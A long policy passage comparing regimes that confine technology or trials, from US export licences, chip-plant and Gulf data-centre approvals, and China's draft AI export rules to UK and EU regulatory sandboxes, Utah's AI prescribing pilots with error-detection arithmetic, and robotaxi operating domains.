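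The company's application covers only her. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) call for her passport, visa and work permit, along with a résumé that explains any gaps. The company must also describe where she will work, which technology she will see and what she will do with it, and "for research purposes" is not enough. BIS says it will approve the application if the company accepts its conditions and there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong people.

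The company must also submit a technology control plan, which explains how it will keep the designs from foreign employees who are not permitted to see them. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* list six parts: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and self-evaluation. At the Ohio firm, the plan might call for a locked laboratory and a separate server that only named people can access.

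Once BIS grants the licence, the engineer signs a statement that she understands its terms and will get any required authorisation before passing on the technology. Each year the company reports whether her job or immigration status has changed. If she leaves, it must report her departure and, if it knows, where she went. These reports let BIS track her status, but BIS can't remove what she has learned. The licence also depends heavily on the employer following its own plan, just as URENCO's rule on foreigners depended on a security officer passing on a name.

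Universities have a large exemption from export rules for the results of fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers intend to publish and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. A sponsor may briefly check a paper to protect a patent or its own confidential data. But under BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the exemption does not apply while a sponsor can stop publication for other reasons. It also does not cover controlled technology that a company gives researchers to use in their work.

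The exemption keeps laboratories open to foreign students, and universities would be hard to run without it. It also makes export law weakest where people publish freely. A company that keeps a powerful AI training method secret may need a licence before showing it to some foreign employees, while a university team that publishes the same method generally does not need one.

The government has left a wide gap in its controls, even for secret work. In October 2022, it stopped requiring licences for US companies to share technology related to certain controlled advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with Chinese nationals in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. The government review it describes examined 76 of 17,801 approved licences for exports to China and found that none broke the rules.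 That finding is reassuring about how officials handled applications, but it does not cover technology that could be shared without a licence.

### Chip plants with advance permission

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a validated end-user programme, begun in 2007, that lets named foreign facilities receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS reviews each site before approving it and can withdraw approval later.

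The programme became important to Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies that make many of their memory chips in China. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China but temporarily exempted the two companies. South Korea's government pressed for a more lasting exemption, and a year later the Commerce Department broadened the companies' validated status so that their Chinese plants could keep receiving equipment without individual licences.

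The Trump administration reversed this. BIS published its decision to revoke the approvals in September 2025, and three plants in China lost them at the end of that year (Miller Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* called the old arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and said that Korean- and Taiwanese-owned plants in China, which include Samsung's, now needed licences, with limits on their capacity and level of technology.

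SK Hynix now works under annual licences that allow a limited quantity of equipment but none for expansion or upgrades (Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). Even this simple rule has led to a dispute over the company's wish to put equipment into an empty clean room at its plant in Dalian. The company says the room already exists, while US officials see a possible expansion and have held up approval.

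In an argument aimed at Washington, SK Hynix said that more production in Dalian would help pay for new plants in New York State, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). By early December its American subsidiary, Solidigm, had given up its option on land there for a $45 billion project. The New York governor's office blamed the federal government for failing to clear the way. Ma (2026), in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*, relayed Reuters' report of this in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, along with Chinese analysts' claims that US controls were cutting off money for American factories. The analysts have an obvious interest in saying so, but New York did lose the planned investment.

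Export controls on chip plants have worked better than most such boundaries, at least as a means of control. A chip plant needs a steady supply of spare parts and chemicals, so the United States can still put pressure on it years after the original equipment arrived. An AI company has similar control while it runs a model on its own servers, because it can close a customer's account, but it loses that control once the customer has a copy of the weights.

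### Chips for data centres in the Gulf

In autumn 2024 the Commerce Department extended the validated end-user programme to data centres. An approved data centre outside the United States could receive advanced AI chips without a licence for each shipment if it took security measures, vetted its customers and allowed US inspections. The department wanted to let American companies sell chips in places such as the Gulf while keeping track of who used them.

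In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration expanded this idea into a much larger system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers with different licensing rules for advanced chips and some model weights. The rule was also meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres outside China. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publicly opposed it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. According to Miller Chevalier, the administration still had not formally repealed the rule by mid-2026, but had told exporters that the earlier rules remained in force. Those would include the 2024 programme for data centres.

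The administration mostly made separate deals with Gulf countries. The annual report of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) allow them to invest in advanced American chips under "strong security conditions", which it does not list. In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE, but not Saudi Arabia, into the group of countries with the most favourable access to licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying each time (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

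Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that access to AI chips under the UAE's upgraded status depends on approval of each company, and Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) confirms that only listed parties can receive certain advanced chips without a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects some press reports that the upgrade made AI hardware licence-free for the whole country. An American supplier can send such chips to a data centre in Abu Dhabi without a licence only if the company receiving them and every end user are on BIS's list. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) adds that the supplier must still check for sanctions and forbidden uses, and that companies in the UAE, including subsidiaries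 of American AI firms, can apply to join the list.

According to Baker McKenzie's summary, BIS justified this widening by citing the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its help in a recent military operation, its promise to enforce export controls and the two countries' close commercial ties. Only the promise concerns what happens to the chips, and it is about future behaviour rather than how well Gulf data centres have guarded their chips so far. The list of approved companies may still work well, but that will depend on BIS removing members that break the terms, even when they are important customers or allies.

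Smugglers have other ways around a list of approved sites. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. BIS made 1,840 checks on exported goods in the 2025 financial year, nearly all after shipment. These checks can show whether a server is in the right building, but a Chinese company can rent it over the internet without moving it.

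In November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule that covers remote access to advanced chips. The rule also sharply cut back a fast track for chips handled by approved packaging and testing companies, to stop Chinese firms from obtaining them through shell companies in other countries (Lee, 2026, *US closes the "fast track" for AI chips routed through South-East Asia*, in Korean). Controlling remote use requires limits on who may use the chips as well as where they are kept, so data centre operators must know who their customers are in addition to securing their sites.

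### China's draft controls

China treats remote use differently. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), Chinese companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the ministry publishes a final list, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

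Suppose a Chinese developer has a restricted model and a customer in Brazil. Under the draft, the developer would need a licence to install the model in a Brazilian data centre, but could serve the same customer from Shanghai without one. This makes sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology in China while selling its use abroad. The ministry says it also wants to prevent misuse, but the draft does much less to achieve this, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can get it just as easily from a server in Shanghai. Foreign developers could also use the service for distillation, unless the developer stopped them.

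The proposals would also affect the two Korean chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes a provision that would require Beijing's approval to export a method of bonding the layers of flash-memory chips. Both companies have reportedly agreed to license patents for this method from China's leading flash-memory maker. The chips themselves would not be on the export-control list. If the draft becomes law, the companies may need Chinese permission to take the method out of China, as well as American permission to send equipment there.

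## Regulatory sandboxes in finance

A financial sandbox helps a new product reach customers, unlike pathogen laboratories and export controls, which keep something in. In most countries a firm needs a licence before it can lend money, sell insurance or give investment advice, and a start-up with an untested idea may struggle to get one. A sandbox lets the start-up try its idea with a few real customers under supervision. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, opened the first one in 2016. According to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, a review of its innovation services, more than 95 other regulators have since copied it.

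### Relaxing rules and adding them

The FCA report that proposed the scheme, *Regulatory sandbox*, describes a "safe space" where businesses can test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". This is roughly the reverse of biosafety, where rules restrict work that would otherwise be allowed, such as growing a pathogen on an open bench. A start-up lender needs the FCA's permission to make any loans, and the sandbox makes that permission easier to get.

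The FCA hopes that a sandboxed product will do well in its trial and go on general sale, so it expects to remove the boundary within months. A BSL-4 laboratory, by contrast, succeeds if nothing dangerous ever gets out. Financial harm is also easier to repair. A firm that overcharges 200 trial customers can repay them, so it is reasonable to let firms make some small-scale mistakes, but nobody can reverse a death from SARS. Governments that adopt sandboxes for AI, as the EU's AI Act requires its member states to do, are therefore borrowing a procedure that regulators designed for releasing products.

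The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page says the British scheme is "not regulatory exempt", so a firm that carries out a regulated activity still needs authorisation. The FCA can make this easier by granting a restricted authorisation, which covers only the agreed test. It can also waive its own rules where they are too burdensome for the test, but it can't waive national or international law. Where it can offer neither a waiver nor formal guidance, it may promise in a letter not to discipline the firm. That promise lasts only as long as the test, and customers who lose money can still make a claim against the firm.

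### Getting in and getting out

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* list five entry tests. The product must fall within the FCA's remit and be intended for the British market. It must be genuinely new, which the FCA judges partly by whether a search turns up similar products. It must benefit consumers, for example through lower prices or stronger security. The firm must be ready, with a test plan, enough money and a way to compensate customers if things go wrong. Finally, the firm must need the sandbox, so one with a large compliance department, or a business that fits easily within existing rules, will probably fail.

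According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff make a first check of the application within two or three weeks, and a panel of senior officials takes another 8 to 12 weeks to decide. A case officer then helps the firm prepare, and the firm applies separately for any restricted authorisation it needs. The test usually lasts about six months and involves a limited number of customers. Safeguards vary from test to test. Examples in the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* include extra capital, simulated attacks on a firm's computers, and a qualified adviser who checks investment advice generated by software.

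Within three months of finishing its test, the firm must send the FCA a report on the results. If the test went well, the firm can apply to have the restrictions lifted and become an ordinary authorised firm. According to CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation*, the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants in the first year, and 41 of those 50 had tested their products or were doing so. Of the firms that completed the first round of tests, 90% were moving towards a wider launch, and most of those with restricted authorisations later received full ones.

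Many firms accepted into the FCA's sandbox never reached customers. In the FCA's ten-year figures, only 36% of accepted retail lenders and 44% of accepted wholesale firms, which serve other businesses, went on to test their product. The scheme also suits some business models badly. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA outlines lessons learned in year one of its Regulatory Sandbox* (2017) notes that small start-ups had trouble getting authorised as insurers, even for a test.

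### An insurer for cyclists

Laka, a London start-up that insures bicycles, was an early participant. The FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority provides update regulatory sandbox* lists it in the second group of firms under its original name, Insure A Thing. Laka pays claims first, then divides the cost among its members at the end of the month and adds a 25% fee (Laka, 2017), whereas an ordinary insurer collects premiums in advance and keeps whatever it does not pay out. If 400 members had similar bicycles and thieves took one worth £2,000, each member would owe £5 plus a fee of £1.25. Each member's monthly bill is capped at around the market price of insurance.

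This made Laka hard to classify legally. One of the founders told NS Insurance that paying out first and collecting later made it look more like a consumer lender than an insurance company. The FCA gave Laka an informal opinion on which regulated activities it was carrying out. Laka then altered its model slightly, applied for a restricted authorisation, and agreed a test plan with the FCA that included safeguards for customers. According to BikeBiz's *Fintech start up creates disruptive peer enabled cycle insurance*, Laka insured only bicycles worth between £1,000 and £7,500, and required owners to send photographs and use an approved lock.

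Nobody made a claim from January to March 2018, so members paid nothing for those months, and they paid only a small amount in April. Laka calculated that the average customer, with a bicycle worth £2,187, had saved about £47 compared with the market price. The company then left the sandbox, and the FCA says it now operates on a larger scale without restrictions.

The trial was a good deal for those customers, but four months with hardly any claims were a weak test of an insurer. A harder test would be a month in which thieves take dozens of bicycles, the members' bills reach the cap, and someone else has to cover the rest. A small group of carefully chosen cyclists was unlikely to have such a month, especially in winter.

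### What the funding studies found

Most of the statistical evidence on sandboxes concerns firms' funding. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, collected data on the capital that British fintech firms raised between 2014 and 2019. The FCA admitted firms in groups at different dates, so the researchers could compare changes in funding at firms that had entered the sandbox with changes at firms that had not entered by then. This comparison makes it less likely that a general boom explains a rise in funding after entry.

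Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. The researchers think the sandbox helped by giving investors more information about firms and by reducing the cost of dealing with regulation. Several patterns fit this explanation. The gain in funding was larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about. More of the money came from first-time and foreign investors. The gain was smaller where the chief executive had a background in financial law and so needed the FCA's guidance less.

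Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, were less sure that the sandbox itself helped its participants. They paired each sandbox firm with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year, and then estimated an equation of this form:

outcome = α + β × (ever admitted) + γ × (after entry) + controls

β measures how sandbox firms differ from the others in general, and γ measures how they change after entering the sandbox. If the FCA only picks strong firms, β will be positive and γ close to zero. The results roughly fit this pattern. Sandbox firms had more employees and raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for the other firms. But sandbox firms raised money in 19.6% of quarters before they entered and 16.2% afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant.

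The two studies are hard to reconcile. Hellmann and his co-authors suggest that part of the disagreement comes from the other team's statistical model, which let the effect of entry vary with a firm's characteristics. Their own funding comparison covered only 38 sandbox firms, so it could easily have missed a modest gain, but it would probably have detected a 50% increase in a firm's chance of raising money in any given quarter. It seems safe to conclude that sandbox firms attract more investment than similar firms, but not that the trial caused the difference.

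Hellmann and his co-authors also looked for effects on firms outside the sandbox. When a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry two and three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. One possible reason is that other firms imitated the entrants. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which lets the public buy shares in start-ups, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms then knew the FCA would probably accept the same arrangement. The statistical evidence for these spillovers is only suggestive, because the researchers examined nine quarters around each entry and found clear effects in just a few. The FCA may also have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

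### What the studies left out

Neither study measured harm to customers. A firm can raise capital and survive for years by serving people well or by charging them fees they do not notice, and the funding figures look the same in both cases.

Cornelli and his co-authors acknowledge that their results do not prove that sandboxes make society better off. This limitation matters because most of these products are for the public. According to the FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026), 64% of recent proposals to the sandbox and a related advice service had a retail element, and 37% involved AI.

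The studies did not measure what regulators learned either, but the FCA does give examples. It recently brought together firms that plan to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, to see how its proposed rules would work in practice. However, a 2019 report for a United Nations adviser, written with a Cambridge research centre, concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial. Laka's experience fits this conclusion, since the FCA answered the firm's main legal question before its trial began. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had also significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need.

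### Critics and a qualified defence

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University and a longtime critic of sandboxes, argued in *Sandbox Boundaries* (2019) that they weaken the rules that protect consumers and the financial system, and that this is justifiable only if regulators learn enough to protect people better elsewhere. She predicted that countries competing for financial-technology firms would loosen their rules further and become reluctant to share what they had learned.

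The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Britain's sandbox remains selective. The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) shows that the regulator accepted 24 of 69 applications in the first round but only 14 of 142 in the year to March 2026, though some of the 142 may still be awaiting a decision. Cooperation between countries has gone badly, as she expected. When an international network of regulators invited firms to run tests in several countries at once, 38 applied and two reached a live trial. The network has not tried again. But the firms had to satisfy every country's entry criteria, so rivalry between regulators may not have been the main obstacle.

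In 2025 Allen added, in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, that regulators learn from an unrepresentative group, because firms that already comply with the law, or believe it does not cover them, have no reason to apply. She also thinks a regulator that has chosen and helped a firm may become its "cheerleader". Her most worrying example comes from law professor Doug Sarro's research on Canadian cryptocurrency trading platforms. Regulators there kept using sandbox arrangements to oversee platforms long after they had nominally left the sandbox, so the special rules came to cover the whole market and the ordinary ones did not replace them. The regulators often acted on unfamiliar risks only after customers had suffered serious harm.

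*Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* makes the related charge of "riskwashing", that a sandbox makes a product look safe without establishing that it is. A test on a few selected customers can't show how the product would affect the financial system, outsiders see little of how the test works, and the regulator helps to design the safeguards that it then has to judge. Zilch, a "buy now, pay later" lender, went through the sandbox and had more than 5.3 million users within five years, according to Financial IT's *Zilch Lands FCA Payments Licence Marking Major Strategic Growth Milestone*. No small trial could show what happens when millions of people borrow in a new way. The FCA discourages firms from applying just to gain its endorsement, but investors and customers may still treat admission as an endorsement. The charge remains mostly an argument about incentives, because nobody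 has measured how many customers a sandbox has misled.

Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell are more favourable in *The Sandbox Paradox*, arguing that a well-designed sandbox could benefit consumers and competitors, partly because firms and regulators can spot mistakes early and correct them quickly. Their main concern is fairness to firms left outside. A sandbox has to offer some relief from regulation to be useful, but that relief gives the chosen firms an advantage over their rivals. A novelty test makes this worse, since it can exclude the second firm with a good idea, and regulators may be poor judges of what is new. The FCA also gives rejected applicants no detailed feedback and no right of appeal, whereas applicants rejected from Utah's financial sandbox must receive a written explanation.

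Some sandboxes have tried to reduce this privilege. Utah counts it in an applicant's favour if a competitor is already taking part. Australia went further in 2016 and let any firm that met certain conditions start testing after notifying the regulator, without individual approval. This treats rivals more equally, but the regulator no longer examines each product and agrees safeguards before customers sign up.

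## Regulatory sandboxes and supervised pilots for AI

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires every member state to run a sandbox for AI or share one with another country. Sandboxes matter most for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps diagnose disease, because their makers must show that the systems meet a long list of requirements.

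### From application to exit report

Under Article 58 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, any company that develops or plans to develop an AI system can apply to join a regulatory sandbox, either alone or with a customer that will use the system. The authority must answer within three months, and small firms pay nothing unless the trial has exceptional costs.

The European Commission adopted more detailed rules in November 2026. Under their preamble, which appears in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), authorities should consider whether a project raises an unsettled legal question and how much they could learn from it about a whole sector. The system must be innovative, but a new use for existing technology counts. Rejected applicants can appeal, unlike those rejected by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

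A start-up might want to use a regulatory sandbox to test software that shows radiologists urgent hospital scans first. *Chapter VI* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires it to agree a plan with the authority, setting out the trial's objectives, conditions, timeframe, methods and requirements. If the trial involves real patients, the plan must also state where it will take place, which patients it will include, how long it will last and how staff will monitor it.

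In return, regulators may not fine the start-up for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws, such as data-protection law, only if the regulators responsible for those laws helped to supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. A patient harmed by the software can still claim damages.

Any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be adequately mitigated. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority may suspend the test or remove the company from the sandbox, but it is not strictly required to. If it does either, it must tell the Commission's AI Office. Article 57 also directs authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI", which gives an official reluctant to stop a dangerous test some legal justification for letting it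 continue.

When the trial ends, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities and their results. If the company asks, the authority also provides written proof of the activities completed successfully. The company can show both documents to the bodies that check high-risk products, which must take them "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent. Under the Commission's rules, leaving a sandbox is not an approval and creates no presumption that the product complies with the law. This partly answers critics who accuse financial sandboxes of "riskwashing", though customers may not distinguish leaving a sandbox from being approved.

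The exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, and even the Commission needs the company's consent to read it. A company whose product did badly can therefore keep the details from competitors who might make the same mistake. Authorities must still publish their annual reports, or abstracts of them, and those reports must cover incidents and lessons learned.

### Testing on real people without a sandbox

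A company can also test a high-risk system in real conditions outside any sandbox. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this route, which falls under Article 60 of the AI Act. The company sends a testing plan to the national authority that polices products on the market. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

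The company gets no exit report from such a test and no protection from fines. It also cannot avoid the conditions by calling the test research, because the Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, opened this route to more companies. The route already covered sensitive uses such as recruitment, and now also covers AI in products such as medical devices and toys. For a further group of products, including cars, aircraft and now machinery, each country may decide whether to allow tests and must write its own framework if it does. Companies that are confident about the law may prefer this route, which would leave regulators with a less representative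 group to learn from in the sandboxes.

### Spain's sandbox and the missed deadline

The AI Act originally gave member states until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running. A year before that deadline, only Spain had one, according to a count by the researcher Deirdre Ahern cited in Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament research note. Five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not disclosed their plans. More sandboxes may have opened since.

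Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk systems. AESIA, the country's AI supervisor, drew on the experience to publish guidelines in December 2025 on how to comply with the EU AI Act, which are also useful to companies that never entered the sandbox. The guidelines are evidence that the regulator learned how to apply the law, but they don't show whether the 12 systems were safe. The Act's high-risk requirements were not yet in force, so the companies were practising compliance, and protection from fines mattered little.

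The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for national sandboxes to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

The new dates leave little time for a trial. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company that makes recruitment software has four months before the requirements apply to it, and the authority may take three of those months to consider its application. The Commission encourages countries to run pilot projects earlier, which would help, but does not require it.

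Marcelin also warns that authorities will have uneven resources and that companies may choose the least demanding sandbox. Article 58 strengthens this incentive, because taking part in one country's sandbox has the same legal effect across the Union. The Commission's answer is a common set of selection criteria and templates, which should make the paperwork consistent, but a small authority may still lack people who can examine a complicated model.

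European governments are becoming more willing to relax rules inside regulatory sandboxes of every kind. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes, which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that member states have agreed on common principles that allow sandboxes to include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The AI Act's own sandboxes offer only the protection from fines.

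### Utah's prescribing pilots

The US state of Utah lets AI systems prescribe medicines to patients. Becker's Hospital Review describes two pilots there in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). In the first, a company's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In the second, which began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit.

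Renewing a prescription is the easier task because a doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. The AI mainly has to notice whether anything has changed, such as whether the patient now takes another medicine that interacts with the drug. Nolla Health's system has to judge whether the patient has acne and then pick a treatment.

The state has limited the damage the system can do by restricting it to a short list of topical treatments. The list excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. If the software enforces the list, a patient who manipulates the system also cannot get an opioid from it. The system could still make errors such as mistaking a more serious skin disease for acne, or giving a retinoid cream to someone who is pregnant, which doctors usually advise against.

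Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample. In these later stages, a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician finds the mistake.

### What error rate each stage could detect

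Suppose the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 cases. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a short run of patients may happen to contain none. If each case has the same probability *p* of a serious error, and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* cases is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With an error rate of 3%, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases is 0.97^100, or just under 5%. A first stage without errors is therefore good evidence against a rate much above 3%, but not against 2% or 1%. After *n* cases without an error, the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is about 3 divided by *n*. This limit is about 0.6% after 500 cases, or about 0.75% if only the 400 cases of the second stage are counted.

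The chance that the physician sees at least one serious error depends heavily on the size of Nolla Health's weekly sample. The table gives that chance, assuming 20 cases a week for illustration.

| True rate of serious errors | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | One weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | over 99% | 46% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 2% |

Checking the first 500 cases would almost certainly reveal an error rate of 1%, but probably not a rate of one in a thousand. The weekly sample is much less effective for detecting that a system has become worse. If the service treats 400 patients a week and its rate of serious errors rises to 1%, it will make four serious errors a week. The physician, checking 20 cases a week, would take between five and six weeks on average to find the first one, and by then about 22 patients would have received a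 seriously wrong decision. Complaints from patients might reveal the problem sooner.

These figures also assume that the physician recognises every serious error. A physician who has approved dozens of sensible prescriptions in a row may start to skim. If the physician spots only half of the serious errors, 100 cases with no reported serious errors are compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

An overall rate can also hide a problem in one group of patients. Skin conditions look different on dark skin, and if only 25 of the first 500 patients have dark skin, even a perfect record among those 25 would be consistent with an error rate of about 11% for that group. The renewal pilot has the same problem with individual drugs. A thousand error-free renewals spread evenly over 200 medications would include only five for each, too few to rule out a 45% error rate for any single drug.

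Acne creams are still a sensible place for the pilot to start, because most mistakes are minor and reversible. Doctors also make prescribing errors, so the fairest test would compare the AI's error rate with that of doctors who see similar patients. Utah could also get more from the same number of reviews by checking more cases from small groups and by loosening supervision only when both the patient count is high enough and the results are good enough.

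### The SANDBOX Act and Public Citizen's objections

*The Sandbox Configurator* (2025) notes that the White House's AI Action Plan provides for sandboxes run by individual federal agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration. The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would give the White House a much larger role. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal rule that stood in the way of its AI product. The agency responsible for the rule would weigh the benefits against the risks to health, safety and consumers, but the Office could overrule a refusal. Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

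The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Its ten-year limit on waivers is long for a trial. Utah can get most of the useful information from its acne pilot within a year or two, and an AI product that keeps its waiver for ten years will change many times in that period. The White House's power to overrule agencies is another weakness, because an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration is likely to know more about the particular danger.

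Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, opposes AI sandboxes altogether. Skerry's fact sheet for the group, *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services, Fintech, and AI*, argues that sandboxes roll back public protections for the sake of innovation. Most of its case comes from Hilary Allen's work on financial sandboxes, including her objections that they are expensive to run, that firms never really leave them, and that a regulator faced with unfamiliar technology "becomes the student". The fact sheet urges Congress to reject two House bills, including one on AI in financial services.

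Her complaint about lost protections applies more strongly to Cruz's bill than to the European scheme. A waiver removes a rule that Congress or an agency thought necessary, while a company in an EU sandbox is working towards compliance and remains liable for the harm it causes. Her worry about firms that never leave applies to both. Article 58 limits participation to a period that suits the project, but the authority can extend that period, and there is no maximum.

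Skerry is also right that ten years of financial sandboxes have produced little evidence of public benefit. This is a good reason to distrust pilots that measure only the company's growth, but a weaker objection to a pilot like Utah's, where a physician examines individual decisions and could publish how many were wrong.

### Why a defined use matters

Acne prescribing is easy to test because each patient is one case and a doctor can judge whether the decision was right. A general-purpose model has no equivalent unit to count, because its users ask it to do tasks as different as writing software, explaining an illness and drafting a contract. A clean record on contracts is no evidence about its medical advice. *The Sandbox Configurator* cites a white paper from FARI, a Brussels AI institute, which found that the effectiveness of sandboxes depends on building participation around particular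 use cases.

The worst dangers of general-purpose models are also too rare to find by sampling. To show, with the same confidence as before, that fewer than one answer in a million gives serious help to someone building a weapon, reviewers would need about three million answers, none of which gave such help. The prompts would also have to come from people trying hard to misuse the model, and a sandbox for law-abiding companies does not attract them. Developers instead hire experts to attack the model, which can reveal a dangerous ability without waiting for it to appear by chance.

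*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act takes a product-safety approach to regulating AI. A regulator can check whether scan-sorting software puts the right scans first, but a model that people use for thousands of purposes has no single purpose to check it against.

The Digital Omnibus allows the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox for most systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, which would include many chatbots, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Such a sandbox could settle how a chatbot should meet a particular legal requirement, but a few months with selected users would not reveal everything the underlying model can do.

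Companies can still use a sandbox to test one defined use of a general model. A hospital might test a model for summarising the letters that patients take home, with a doctor checking each summary against the medical record. A good result would support using that version of the model for the same task in similar hospitals. Developers now replace their models several times a year, so the hospital would have to repeat at least part of the trial each time it switched models.

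## Robotaxis limited to approved areas

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are the most mature case of AI confined to a place. They do one job on roads that a regulator has approved, and anyone with the records can compare their crashes with their mileage. Waymo, the largest American operator, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

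### The operational design domain

A robotaxi's operational design domain is the conditions in which its maker has designed it to drive itself, including the roads, speeds, weather and hours. California approves each company's domain and holds the company to it. In June 2022 the state's Public Utilities Commission gave Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, the commission's first permit to charge fares for driverless rides. Cruise could run 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph. It could not run them in heavy rain, fog or smoke, or in any hail, sleet or snow. The streets are emptier at those hours, and a crash at 30 mph is less likely to kill than a faster one.

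The car's software enforces most of this. It plans routes on a map of the service area, so a passenger can't get a ride to an address outside it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their domain. The manufacturer must also explain what a car will do if conditions change during a trip. In dense fog, for example, a car might pull over and stop.

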